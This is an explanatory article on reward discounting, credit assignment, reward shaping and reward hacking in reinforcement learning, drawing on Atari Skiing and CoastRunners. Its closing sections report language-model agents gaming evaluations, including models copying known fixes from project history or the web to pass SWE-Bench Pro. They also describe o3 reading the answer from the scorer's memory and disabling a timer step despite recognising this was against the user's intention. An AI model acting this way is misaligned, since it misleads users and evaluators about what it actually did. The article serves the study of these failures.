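They prove that a scheme is time consistent exactly when the weights it gives future rewards at a later step are proportional to the weights it gave those same rewards earlier. If an agent initially counts a reward at step 50 twice as much as one at step 60, it must still do so when it reaches step 40. The moving window fails this test. With a two-step window, the agent at step 1 gives step 2 full weight and step 3 none, but at step 2 it weighs them equally.

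| Scheme | Weight that an agent at step k gives to step t | Time consistent? |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 1 | Yes |
| Fixed lifetime of m steps | 1 up to step m, then 0 | Yes |
| Geometric | γ^(t − k) | Yes |
| Quadratic, by age | 1/t² | Yes |
| Moving window of H steps | 1 for H steps from now, then 0 | No |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ(t − k)) | No |

If the weights depend only on the delay, geometric discounting is the only consistent scheme, as Strotz showed in 1955. Suppose the weights for delays of 0, 1 and 2 days are w₀, w₁ and w₂. Rewards that are one and two days away today will be zero and one day away tomorrow. For the agent to keep the same preference between them, w₂/w₁ must equal w₁/w₀. The same goes for every later pair, so each weight is the same fraction γ of the one before.

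With hyperbolic discounting, the relative value of two rewards changes as they get closer. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but after 30 days they choose $100 at once over $110 the next day. A hyperbolic discounter with κ = 0.2 per day makes the same choices. From 30 days away, it values the $100 at $14.29 and the $110 at $15.28. When the day comes, it values the $100 at $100 and the $110 at only $91.67. A geometric discounter would take the $110 both times if its daily γ was above 0.909, and the $100 both times if it was lower.

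Inconsistent discounting can lose an agent all of its reward, as the moving window shows. Yet Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs commonly search a fixed number of moves ahead and that this seldom seems to hurt their play, probably because few games offer a reward that keeps growing while the player waits. They also prove that a discounting scheme close to a consistent one can do only limited harm, so rounding errors in γ are not a concern. An agent that knows its weights will change may gain by giving up some reward to commit itself in advance.

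Time consistency alone does not make a score sensible, though. The plain sum of rewards is time consistent, but an agent maximising it can still wait forever.

### Scoring an agent while it learns

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turns the definition into a test that a computer can run. The test generates random programs in BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and uses each one as an environment. Short programs come up more often in random sampling, so simple environments automatically get more weight. An agent's score is its average total reward per trial.

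The test uses undiscounted trials of a fixed length. It could not rely on a limit on total reward, because there was no way to know whether a random program would respect it. Geometric discounting would have worked, and would have allowed a trial to stop once the remaining rewards were too small to matter. The test doesn't use it because an agent starts out ignorant and learns as it goes, and discounting gives the least weight to the late steps, when the agent has probably learnt the most.

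In a made-up example, a quick learner earns no reward for 10 steps and then 0.6 per step, while a slow learner earns none for 100 steps and then 0.9 per step.

| Score | Quick learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum, 100 steps | 54 | 0 |
| Plain sum, 1,000 steps | 594 | 810 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99, endless run | 54.3 | 32.9 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.999, endless run | 594.0 | 814.3 |

At γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry 63 per cent of the weight, and the slow learner earns nothing in them. It ranks higher only if γ is above about 0.9955 or, under the plain sum, if the trial lasts more than 280 steps. Summing over a fixed trial length weights every step in the trial equally, but the evaluator still has to choose the length.

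Legg and Veness found something similar when they tested real agents. In trials of 100,000 steps, the highest score went to MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, the theoretical agent that Legg and Hutter treat as perfect. In shorter trials MC-AIXI ranked lower, while the simpler agents kept their order relative to each other. Legg and Veness attribute this to MC-AIXI's complex model of the world, which seems slow to learn but the most powerful in the end. Discounting rewards gave results similar to those of shorter undiscounted trials. They add that even 100,000 steps may have been too few for some of the more complicated agents to reach their best performance.

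### A test that can stop at any time

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, object that environments with a limited total reward will typically give out most of it early. One of Legg and Hutter's examples has this problem. The agent can go up or down, and at step k it earns 2^(−k) if its latest action differs from the one before. An agent that moves at random collects about half of the total, or 0.5. An agent that moves at random for ten steps and then alternates perfectly forever collects about 0.5005, because less than a thousandth of the reward was left when it spotted the pattern.

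Other environments delay their rewards. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe reply that a delay generally takes a longer program, which lowers the environment's weight. There are exceptions, since "give no reward until step 1,000,000" is also a short instruction.

Their other main objection is that the simplest environments dominate the score. By their estimate, the 16 or so environments with a complexity of 4 bits or less would have about 95 per cent of the weight. A highly intelligent agent that was careless in simple environments would score badly. Many of these environments also give the same reward whatever the agent does, so they can't be used to distinguish good agents from poor ones.

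To fix this, they let rewards range from −1 to 1 and use only balanced environments, in which an agent acting at random has an expected score of 0. They also require that the agent's actions can always still affect its rewards. The score in each environment is the average reward per step. Averaging wouldn't work with Legg and Hutter's limit of 1 on total reward, because the average would shrink to 0 as the number of steps grew.

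The test based on these environments adapts to the agent. It starts with an environment of complexity 1 and a trial of one microsecond. After each trial, the test makes the next one half as long again and multiplies the complexity by one plus half the average reward. An average of 0.5 therefore raises the complexity by 25 per cent, and an average of −0.5 lowers it by the same percentage. Every trial uses a new environment. The score is the mean over all the trials so far, so the evaluator can stop at any time. A slow agent, such as a person, gets zeros at first, but the short trials pass quickly. The first 35 take less than three seconds altogether, and each one after that lasts more than a second.

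Measuring trials in seconds instead of steps makes agents harder to compare, because each agent controls its own pace. Hernández-Orallo (2010), in *On Evaluating Agent Performance in a Fixed Period of Time*, illustrates this with students who have half an hour to do exercises. One attempts five and gets four right, while another guesses at 5,000 and gets 50 right. The guesser has the higher total but averages 0.01 per exercise, compared with 0.8 for the first student.

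An agent can also inflate its average reward by acting quickly at random until it happens to be ahead, and then stopping. Hernández-Orallo calculates that where each reward is either 1 or −1, well-timed stopping gives a random agent an expected average of about 0.58, when it should score 0. To prevent this, the test counts fewer of an agent's steps the longer it rests. If the agent takes 100 actions in the first half of a trial and then stops, only the first 50 count.

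The final score still depends on when the evaluator stops the test, and speed matters most when the test is short. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe expect a person to score 0 if the test ends within microseconds and more than 0 after several minutes.

Some theorists avoid choosing a trial length by judging agents only in the long run. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) do this for AIQI, an agent that predicts its return from each action without modelling its environment. They prove that, under certain assumptions, AIQI's expected future return late in its life is within any chosen margin of the best still possible. Early mistakes don't count, even irreversible ones, because the comparison starts from the agent's current situation.

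The proof uses geometric discounting, with returns scaled to a maximum of 1. Suppose γ is 0.99 and an agent could walk 1,000 steps and then earn 1 at every step from then on, but it never moves and earns nothing. Its return is only 0.00004 below the best possible, so it would count as near-optimal with a margin of 0.001.

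## Atari Skiing: a penalty that arrives at the end

In the video game Skiing, some agents learn to stand still at the top of the slope. Researchers use Skiing and 56 other games for the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s, as a standard test for learning agents. The player steers a skier through 20 gates, each marked by a pair of flags, and tries to reach the bottom as fast as possible. Hitting a tree or a flag stops the skier for a moment. Each missed gate carries a five-second penalty, which the game adds to the time only at the finish.

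The score is the total time in hundredths of a second, with a minus sign. A run of 40 seconds with no missed gates scores −4,000, and each missed gate lowers the score by another 500. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) lists scores of −4,337 for an average human player, −17,098 for random play and −3,272 for the best possible run.

### When the game charges for time

Published descriptions of the game disagree about when the agent is penalized for elapsed time. According to Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues, the agent receives no reward until the end of the run. *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm* (Wang and Ueda, 2021) describes a small negative reward at every step, with only the gate penalty delayed. The Farama Foundation's official documentation, *Skiing*, lists seconds as the only reward but doesn't specify when the agent receives them.

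A student project, *reinforcement learning skiing*, shows when the current version of the software applies each penalty. Its agents received −6 or −7 at every step and one large negative reward at the finish. Each step covers four frames of a game that runs at 60 frames per second, so it lasts 6.67 hundredths of a second, which fits a penalty of one point per hundredth. The game therefore penalizes time as it passes and missed gates at the end.

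*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) calls this reward "malformed and sparse". Strictly speaking, it isn't sparse, because it is never zero. But every step before the finish brings the same penalty whether the skier is heading for a gate or a tree, so these rewards carry no information about steering.

### Which way of skiing ranks first

A good run takes about 500 steps. At γ = 0.99, a penalty 500 steps away has a weight of 0.7 per cent, so the 500-point penalty for missing a gate near the top counts as about 3 points. The same penalty counts as 184 points at γ = 0.998 (a weight of 37 per cent) and 476 points at γ = 0.9999 (95 per cent).

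Three runs show how this affects the ranking. In the first, the skier passes every gate in 40 seconds, as did an agent that Wimmer, Soria and colleagues trained in *Teaching Skiing to the Computer*. In the second, the skier goes straight down without steering. *Teaching Skiing to the Computer* reports that this passes nine of the 20 gates, and in the student project it scored −9,013 every time. The 11 missed gates account for 5,500 of those points, and the remaining 3,513 correspond to 35 seconds of skiing, or 527 steps. In the third, the skier stands still until a time limit ends the run after 4,500 steps, and the penalty for missed gates is never applied.

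| Run | Game score | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.998 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every gate, 600 steps | −4,000 | −665 | −2,331 | −3,883 |
| Straight down, 527 steps | −9,013 | −691 | −4,088 | −8,640 |
| Standing still, 4,500 steps | −30,000 | −667 | −3,333 | −24,159 |

The careful run ranks first at all three discount factors. But at γ = 0.99 it beats standing still by less than 2 points out of 665, and a neural network's estimates are rarely accurate enough to detect a difference that small.

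An agent must also discover the careful run before it can prefer it. Early in training, when it can't yet steer through gates, its real choice is between going straight down and standing still. With γ = 0.99 or γ = 0.998, standing still has the higher discounted return, although it gets a game score more than three times as bad. Only γ = 0.9999 ranks the three runs in the same order as the game score.

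The ranking depends heavily on when the game applies the time penalty. If it applied every penalty at the end, standing still would rank first at both γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.998, even above the run that passes every gate.

### Why a low discount factor rewards dawdling

Wang and Ueda noticed that a low γ can teach an agent to delay finishing, because a postponed penalty counts for less. They report that a near-optimal run takes about 500 steps, a random one about 1,300, and one in which the skier slows down a lot about 4,500. At γ = 0.998, the final penalty has a weight of 37 per cent, 7 per cent and about 0.01 per cent in these runs respectively. Delay therefore makes the problem worse, because a slower agent needs a higher γ if the penalty for missed gates is to affect what it learns.

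A short calculation shows when waiting pays. Suppose the skier has missed m gates and will finish T steps from now. Each step costs c = 6.67, so the discounted cost of the rest of the run is

cost = c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) + 500m · γ^T

Collecting the terms that contain T gives

cost = c/(1 − γ) + γ^T · (500m − c/(1 − γ))

The first term is the discounted time penalty for never finishing. If the bracket is positive, a larger T lowers the total penalty, so the agent does best never to finish. This happens when the penalty at the end, measured in seconds, is longer than the effective horizon.

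At γ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100 steps, or 6.7 seconds. The skier should still hurry after missing one gate, but should stop after missing two, because the ten-second penalty is longer than the horizon. At γ = 0.998 the horizon is 33 seconds and the skier should stop after the seventh missed gate. Missing all 20 gates carries a penalty of 100 seconds, or 1,500 steps, so the incentive to wait disappears once the effective horizon exceeds that, at a γ above about 0.9993.

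Wang and Ueda put the minimum discount factor for effective learning at about 1 − 1/500, or 0.998, and warn that learning may still stall at that value. They trained with about 1 − 1/5,000, or 0.9998, well above the range that favors dawdling.

### Training on one score and judging by another

Researchers judge agents on Skiing by the game score, an undiscounted return, but train them on a discounted one. The student project kept γ at 0.99 on the grounds that actions in this game matter mostly in the long term, but that is a reason to use a much higher γ. Over 1,000 steps, a typical run in the project, a γ of 0.99 shrinks the final penalty to 0.004 per cent of its size. The best of the trained agents had a median score of −14,895, well below the score for never touching the controls.

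Some training methods change the reward as well as the discount. Rainbow improves on the deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network, and clips each reward to between −1 and 1. On Skiing this makes the penalty at the finish −1 whether the skier missed one gate or all 20. Wang and Ueda point out that an agent can't learn the game under this rule, and Rainbow scored −12,958. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* trained its agents on a reward that also depended on the skier's direction and speed, then evaluated them on the original one. Rewards given along the way can also teach the wrong behavior. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), an agent rewarded for its position relative to the flags learned to stop between them.

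A lower γ can still produce a better game score because it makes learning less noisy. Wang and Ueda add two reasons from their own experiments. With a high γ, the network has to predict rewards far in the future, and in many games most of those rewards are unrelated to the present action. When γ is above about 0.9999, the differences that matter become as small as the random fluctuations of training, so learning can stall.

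A high γ can also make training unstable. DQN calculates the target for each value using its own estimate for the next situation, so an error in one estimate can spread to others. To limit this, DQN calculates its targets from a frozen copy of the network and refreshes the copy every few thousand updates. The errors can still grow from one refresh to the next, especially when γ is near 1.

Wang and Ueda's algorithm, C-DQN, computes the error at each step against both the frozen copy and the current network, and trains on whichever error is larger. They prove that, on a fixed set of data, refreshing the copy then can't increase the lowest error that training can reach. With γ at about 0.9998, C-DQN scored −3,697 on Skiing, better than the average human. Ordinary DQN with the same settings scored −29,751, roughly the score for standing still. A suitable γ removed the incentive to delay, but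 it wasn't enough by itself to produce an agent that could ski.

No single γ is likely to suit every game. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues tested an existing agent, R2D2, with γ fixed at 0.9999. It scored −4,596 on Skiing and 14,815 on Solaris, a space game with long delays. A variant with a lower γ, trained on longer stretches of play, scored −10,784 on Skiing but 52,501 on Solaris. The longer stretches may account for part of the difference. They also describe the high-γ agent as better than the human baseline on Skiing, although its average score in their results is about 260 points worse.

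### How Agent57 chose its discount factor

DeepMind's Agent57 (2020) was the first agent to beat the average human score on all 57 games. It trains 32 policies at once in a shared network. Each policy has its own γ, from 0.99 to 0.9999, and puts its own weight on a bonus reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The policies that weight the bonus most have the lowest γ, because the bonus arrives at almost every step and a policy can learn to earn it without a long horizon. The policy with no bonus has a γ of 0.9999.

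A selector decides which of the 32 policies to use for each run. It works like a gambler with 32 slot machines who wants to find the one that pays best:

1. Before a run, it picks the policy with the highest average score over recent runs, plus a bonus for policies it has rarely tried. Half the time during training, it picks one at random instead.
2. The agent plays the whole run with that policy.
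3. The selector records the undiscounted game score, without the curiosity bonus, and updates its averages.

The averages cover only the last 160 runs, because a policy that is poor early in training may become the best one later. On Skiing, the selector soon settled on a high γ. In several other games, it started with exploratory policies that had short horizons and moved to longer ones as the agent improved.

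This is a practical way around the delivery robot problem, where an engineer couldn't know how high γ had to be. Each policy still learns from a discounted return, but the selector compares policies by a score that doesn't depend on γ. Adding a selector that chose only γ to R2D2 gave scores of −3,851 on Skiing and 67,306 on Solaris, better on both games than either of the fixed variants. The method needs runs that end and that the agent can repeat many times, so it wouldn't work for a robot that delivers mail forever, because the selector would never have a final score to record.

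Agent57 averaged −4,203 on Skiing, slightly better than the human score of −4,337. Skiing was the last of the 57 games on which it reached human level, which took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, who had access to Agent57's learning curves, report 43.5 billion steps for its best training run in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021). The lower number is for a single run, while Agent57's published results average several, and the two papers may also count steps differently.

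### Carrying the penalty back to the gate

Even with the right γ, an agent has to work out which of several hundred actions caused the penalty. The two basic methods of credit assignment have opposite weaknesses.

Q-learning updates the value of each step from the value of the next one, so the effect of a penalty moves back one step at a time. Suppose an agent repeats the same 500-step run, updating every step once per pass from the values of the previous pass. The first pass changes only the value of the last step, the second pass reaches the step before it, and the penalty doesn't affect the first step's value until the 500th pass. Each update also moves a value only part of the way to its target, to average out chance. If it moves a tenth of the way, it takes about 5,000 passes before half of the penalty has reached the first step.

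The alternative is to wait for the end of the run and credit every action with the total that followed it. The penalty for missing the first gate then reaches the actions that caused it after a single run, but so do the penalties for every other gate. If a skier passes each of the 20 gates half the time, independently, the total penalty varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about 1,100 points, more than twice the penalty for one gate. The agent would need about 76 runs to tell with reasonable confidence that missing the first gate is bad. A single turn of the skis matters much less. If it changes the chance of passing a gate by 5 percentage points, it changes the expected penalty by 25 points, and the agent would need about 32,000 runs to detect the effect.

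Practical agents combine the two methods by adding up the rewards over a stretch of steps and estimating the value of the rest. Agent57 learned from stretches of 160 steps, twice as long as R2D2's. That is still less than a third of a good run on Skiing, so the penalty can affect the estimated value at the first gate only through several intermediate estimates.

### RUDDER: rewarding a change in the forecast

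RUDDER, which Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced in 2018, moves the reward to the step where the outcome became predictable. As Raposo and colleagues describe it, RUDDER trains a network with a memory to read a run step by step and predict the total reward at each point. The difference between one prediction and the next then becomes the reward for that step:

new reward at step t = prediction at t − prediction at t − 1

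For the skier who passes half of the gates, a good predictor starts by expecting ten missed gates and a penalty of 5,000. If the skier misses the first gate, the expected number rises to 10.5, so that step gets a reward of −250. If the skier passes it, the expected number falls to 9.5 and the step gets +250. The two rewards differ by 500, the penalty for one missed gate, and the agent receives its reward immediately.

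Adding up the new rewards over a run cancels every prediction except the first and the last. If the last prediction is correct, the sum is the original return minus the first prediction. That first prediction is the same for every run that starts in the same way, so the plain sum ranks policies as it did before. Discounting, however, now shrinks the penalty far less. Even at γ = 0.9, a penalty that arrives ten steps after the mistake has a weight of 35 per cent, whereas at the end of a 500-step run it would have had practically none.

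This works only if the predictor has learned that gates matter. Otherwise, its forecast won't change when the skier misses one, and the penalty will stay at the finish. Raposo and colleagues also note that RUDDER has to process each run in sequence to learn how to divide the reward, which takes a lot of computation when runs are long.

### Synthetic Returns: linking a reward to earlier moments

Raposo and colleagues' own method keeps a record of every situation in the run so far and learns which of them help to predict the present reward. It fits the formula

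r_t ≈ b(s_t) + g(s_t) × [c(s₀) + c(s₁) + … + c(s_{t−1})]

Here s_t is the situation at step t. The function b is the part of the reward explained by the present situation alone, such as the steady penalty for time. The function c is the contribution of an earlier situation, and g, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets how much earlier situations count at step t. Ideally, g is near 0 on the slope and near 1 at the finish, where the contributions have to add up to the gate penalty. The situation just after a missed gate then gets a strongly negative c.

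Because c depends only on the situation, the agent can calculate it without waiting for the finish. Raposo and colleagues call this number a synthetic return and add it to the agent's reward at that step. On Skiing, they got the best results by training on synthetic returns without the game's own reward.

In one of two smaller tests, the agent moves a paddle to catch 20 falling balls but learns how many it caught only at the end. IMPALA, a standard agent, caught 13 on average after 200 million steps, and did best with γ = 0.99. With synthetic returns, it caught all 20 after 60 million steps, with a lower γ of 0.9.

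The other test puts an unrelated task in the middle. The agent can pick up a key, then spends 60 steps collecting apples worth 1 each, and finally earns 5 for opening a door if it has the key. Raising γ helps little, because it also makes the agent credit picking up the key for the apple rewards, and the number of apples varies from run to run. IMPALA learned to collect the apples but not to pick up the key consistently, while IMPALA with synthetic returns learned to do both.

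IMPALA failed to learn Skiing on its own, but with synthetic returns it reached human level in under 1.5 billion steps, which Raposo and colleagues describe as 25 times faster than Agent57. That figure compares each agent's best training runs, and they acknowledge that results varied substantially between runs and depended on the settings. C-DQN, published the same year, also solved the game. Wang and Ueda estimate that it used less than 0.1 per cent of Agent57's computation, though they had tuned γ to suit the game. Agents therefore reached human level both through better credit assignment and through stable learning with a well-chosen γ.

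Synthetic returns measure association rather than cause. When several situations predict the same reward, the formula doesn't determine which of them gets the credit. The switch g is also based on the assumption that each situation contributes to a single later reward. That assumption fits Skiing, where all the gate penalties arrive together, but not a task in which one early decision affects many later rewards.

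### Long runs by language-model agents

Developers face the same problem when they train language models to work as agents. A run may include hundreds of searches, edits and commands, and the only reward may depend on whether the finished program passes its tests. One common method, group relative policy optimisation, has the model attempt the same task several times and credits every step of an attempt with that attempt's final score minus the group's average. This whole-run estimate is noisy because it penalises useful steps in failed attempts and rewards pointless steps in successful ones.

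Some newer methods assign credit to individual steps. One restarts the model several times from partway through an attempt and averages the final scores. If the average is 40 per cent before a step and 70 per cent after it, the step gets a credit of 30 points. RUDDER also credits steps by the change in forecast, but its forecasts come from a predictor instead of real attempts. Using restarts is less noisy than crediting the whole run, but eight restarts at each of 50 steps would add 400 partial runs to a single attempt. A second model that scores each step needs less computation once trained, but the agent then learns from a proxy reward and may find steps that score well without helping to finish the task.

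## A boat-race game: points that do not measure finishing

In Skiing, the game score was a fair measure of how well an agent skied, and agents went wrong because penalties came late and training discounted them. In CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, the problem was the score itself. Most players try to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course.

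OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on these points. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark because it assumed the score would reflect how well an agent raced. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, yet on average it scored 20 per cent higher than human players. Its score was also higher than a boat could get by completing the course normally.

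Circling earned more points in total, so even an agent that planned perfectly and didn't discount would have had good reason to circle. A short horizon therefore doesn't explain this result.

OpenAI suggested three remedies. The agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish. People could rate its runs, and a very small amount of such feedback might have been enough. Or the agent could train on many similar games and infer that finishing usually matters. OpenAI warned that the agent could also draw the wrong conclusion from this kind of training. After many games with a small penalty for driving off the road, it might treat leaving the road as minor in a setting where much more was at stake.

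### Why designers put rewards along the way

The boat could instead be rewarded only for finishing. That reward measures the right thing, but it is sparse, and an untrained agent acting more or less at random may almost never earn it. Suppose a course has 30 bends and a boat that steers at random gets round each one half the time. It will finish about one run in a billion. Until it does, every run scores 0, so the agent has no evidence that any action is better than another. On a course with ten bends, it would finish about one run in a thousand, which is often enough to learn from.

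Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from the 1980s, became the best-known example of this problem. The player must climb down ladders, jump over a rolling skull and reach a key before scoring any points. DQN, which beat people at many Atari games in 2015, scored 0. Agent57 later passed the average human score, helped by a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations.

When rewards are sparse, designers often add smaller ones for steps on the way, which is called reward shaping. Targets along a boat course can serve this purpose, because a beginner hits a few by accident and learns which way to go. But an agent may keep collecting the small rewards and never finish the course. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm gave an agent on a simulated bicycle a bonus for making progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the bonus on every lap.

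### Circling against finishing

An invented race with round numbers shows what the discount factor can and can't do here. A boat can circle, which pays 10 every 20 steps forever, with the first payment 20 steps away. Or it can finish, which pays 100 once, 60 steps away, and ends the run. The two discounted returns are

circling = 10γ²⁰ + 10γ⁴⁰ + 10γ⁶⁰ + … = 10γ²⁰ / (1 − γ²⁰)

finishing = 100γ⁶⁰

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Circling | Finishing |
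|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 44.9 | 54.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 495 | 94 |

Finishing has the higher return only when γ is between about 0.957 and 0.993. Below that range, the finish is too far away to count for much, and raising γ helps, as it did for the delivery robot. Above it, later laps count enough for circling to have the higher return. Ten laps earn as many points as finishing, so an eleventh puts circling ahead. The average reward is 0.5 per step for circling and 0 for finishing, so circling is also the Blackwell-optimal policy. Lengthening the horizon makes the agent better at maximising these points, which don't measure whether it finishes.

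No fixed prize is large enough for every γ below 1, because the prize needed grows roughly in proportion to the effective horizon. The prize would have to exceed about 525 at γ = 0.999 and about 5,025 at γ = 0.9999.

A time limit works better. If the race stops after 100 steps and the evaluator adds up the points without discounting, circling earns 50 and finishing earns 100. Finishing scores higher under any limit from 60 to 199 steps. But this fix works only when the limit happens to suit the reward, and an evaluator who lets the race run to 300 steps will again rank circling first.

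### A bonus that circling can't collect

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out what form a shaping bonus must take if it is never to change the best policy. The designer first chooses a potential, written Φ (phi), which is any function that assigns a number to each state. For a boat, it could be the distance covered so far. Each time the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its usual reward plus

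bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

To see why this is safe, add up the discounted bonuses over a run that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to γ²Φ(s₂) and every later term except the last. After n steps, the total is

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

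In an endless run with γ below 1, the first term shrinks to 0 as long as Φ is bounded. In a run that ends, the designer removes the term by giving the final state a potential of 0. Either way, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Every policy's discounted return from that state changes by the same amount, so the policies' ranking stays the same. RUDDER's rewards cancel in much the same way.

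Suppose a boat's only reward is 100 for finishing, and Φ is the number of steps of the course it has completed. The boat is at step 30 of 60, and γ is 0.99. Moving forward earns a bonus of 0.99 × 31 − 30, or 0.69, and moving back earns 0.99 × 29 − 30, or −1.29. The agent therefore learns at once which direction is better, without first having to reach the finish by luck.

If the boat circles, going ten steps forward and ten steps back, it returns to the same potential after 20 steps, and the bonuses from one lap total 30γ²⁰ − 30, or about −5.5. If it circles forever, the bonuses total −30. A boat that goes on to finish also collects bonuses totaling −30, because its last step takes it from a potential of 59 to a potential of 0. But it also earns the prize, which is worth 74 from 30 steps away. Finishing is therefore worth 74 more than circling forever, the same difference as without the bonus.

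A more careless bonus pays 1 for each step forward and subtracts nothing for a step back. Every 20-step lap then earns 10, the same as in the invented race. Ng and colleagues proved that any added reward without the potential form can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Wiewiora (2011) showed that a Q-learning agent that receives the bonus makes the same updates as an agent that receives no bonus but starts with the potential as its estimate of each state's value. The potential is thus a first guess, which experience can correct. Most successful robot learning has still used simpler shaping rewards that lack this guarantee, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*. One likely reason is that people find it hard to express advice such as "keep your balance" as a potential.

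By the theorem, adding a potential-based bonus doesn't change which policy is best under the original reward, even when that reward is wrong. In the invented race at γ = 0.999, circling is ahead by about 401, and no such bonus changes that margin.

By OpenAI's account, the agent's reward in CoastRunners was the game's own score, which came from the targets. A designer would have had to replace that score with a reward for finishing before the theorem on potential-based shaping could be useful. DeepMind (2020) instead describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it wasn't potential-based, which suggests that a better bonus would have solved the problem.

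### When a proxy can be hacked

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) divides reward hacking into two overlapping kinds. In the first, the reward is flawed, as in CoastRunners, and the designer has to change what the agent is rewarded for. In the second, the reward is reasonable, but a bug or omission in the environment lets the agent skip the task, and the designer has to fix the environment.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if one policy scores higher than another under the proxy but lower under the true reward. Circling and finishing are two such policies for the boat. The definition compares two rewards under the same discount factor, but the test is also useful for comparing scores such as the delivery robot's discounted return at γ = 0.7 and its long-run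 earnings.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it never reverses the owner's ranking, but it gives the same score to some choices that the owner would rank differently, such as cleaning only the kitchen and cleaning nothing.

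That second proxy is safe only while the robot follows fixed rules. Suppose it can also act at random. If it cleans just the attic, on average one day in ten, it scores an average of 0.1 a day under the proxy and is worth 0.1 a day to the owner. Cleaning just the kitchen every day is worth 1 a day to the owner but scores 0 under the proxy, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

The main result is that, if the agent can follow any policy, including ones that involve chance, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The cleaning robot shows why. If a proxy ties two policies that the owner would rank, mixing a little rewarded behaviour into the worse one can make it score higher under the proxy while the owner would still rank it lower. Considering only policies that score close to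 the maximum under the proxy doesn't avoid the problem. With a finite list of policies, though, there is always some proxy that is simpler or more detailed than the true reward without reversing any of its rankings.

This is less alarming than it sounds, because the definition counts a reversal however small the loss and includes policies that training would be very unlikely to find. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who wrote proxy rewards for nine settings and found that optimising them led to reward hacking in five.

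### Language models and task scores

Passing automatic tests is only a proxy for whether a language-model agent's code works. Since 2025, evaluators have found many agents that pass the tests without doing the task.

The closest parallel to the boat comes from the AI company Poolside. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin report that a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark built from real software projects, rose by 20 per cent over a weekend of training. The new score of about 64 per cent was enough for first place, but the model's scores on other benchmarks did not rise to match. The task files included each project's later history, and the agent had learned to find the reference solution there. After the team removed the history, they found further reward hacking.

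*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain at the coding company Cursor, measures how much such shortcuts add to a score. Jain had a second model audit Claude Opus 4.8's 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro. In 63 per cent of its successes, Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix, usually from the public web. When the project history was sealed and internet access restricted, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. The score of Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent, while that of the older Opus 4.6 fell by less than one percentage point.

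These figures also suggest that Opus could probably have solved most of the bugs itself without copying the fixes. Retrieved fixes made up about 55 of the 87 points, but the score fell by only 14 points when Jain closed the leaks.

The CoastRunners agent had no concept of a race, so it couldn't have known that it was cheating. But language models can often recognise what the user wants. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the independent evaluator METR, examined OpenAI's o3. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program. Instead, it searched the scoring system's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled a step that the timer relied on. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

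METR found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of mostly software tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and o3 eventually cheated in every run of one of these tasks. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the entire scoring function.

Telling o3 not to cheat did little. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reproduces METR's results for one task. o3 cheated in 80 per cent of runs with the original instructions, 80 per cent with "Please do not cheat" added, and 95 per cent when METR asked for methods the designer had probably intended. Each figure comes from only 20 runs, so the increase may be chance. Instructions had more effect in Kouremetis's later test of 22 models on cybersecurity tasks (*Every Model Cheats*, 2026). The strictest warning cut the cheating rate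 from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, although four models cheated more.

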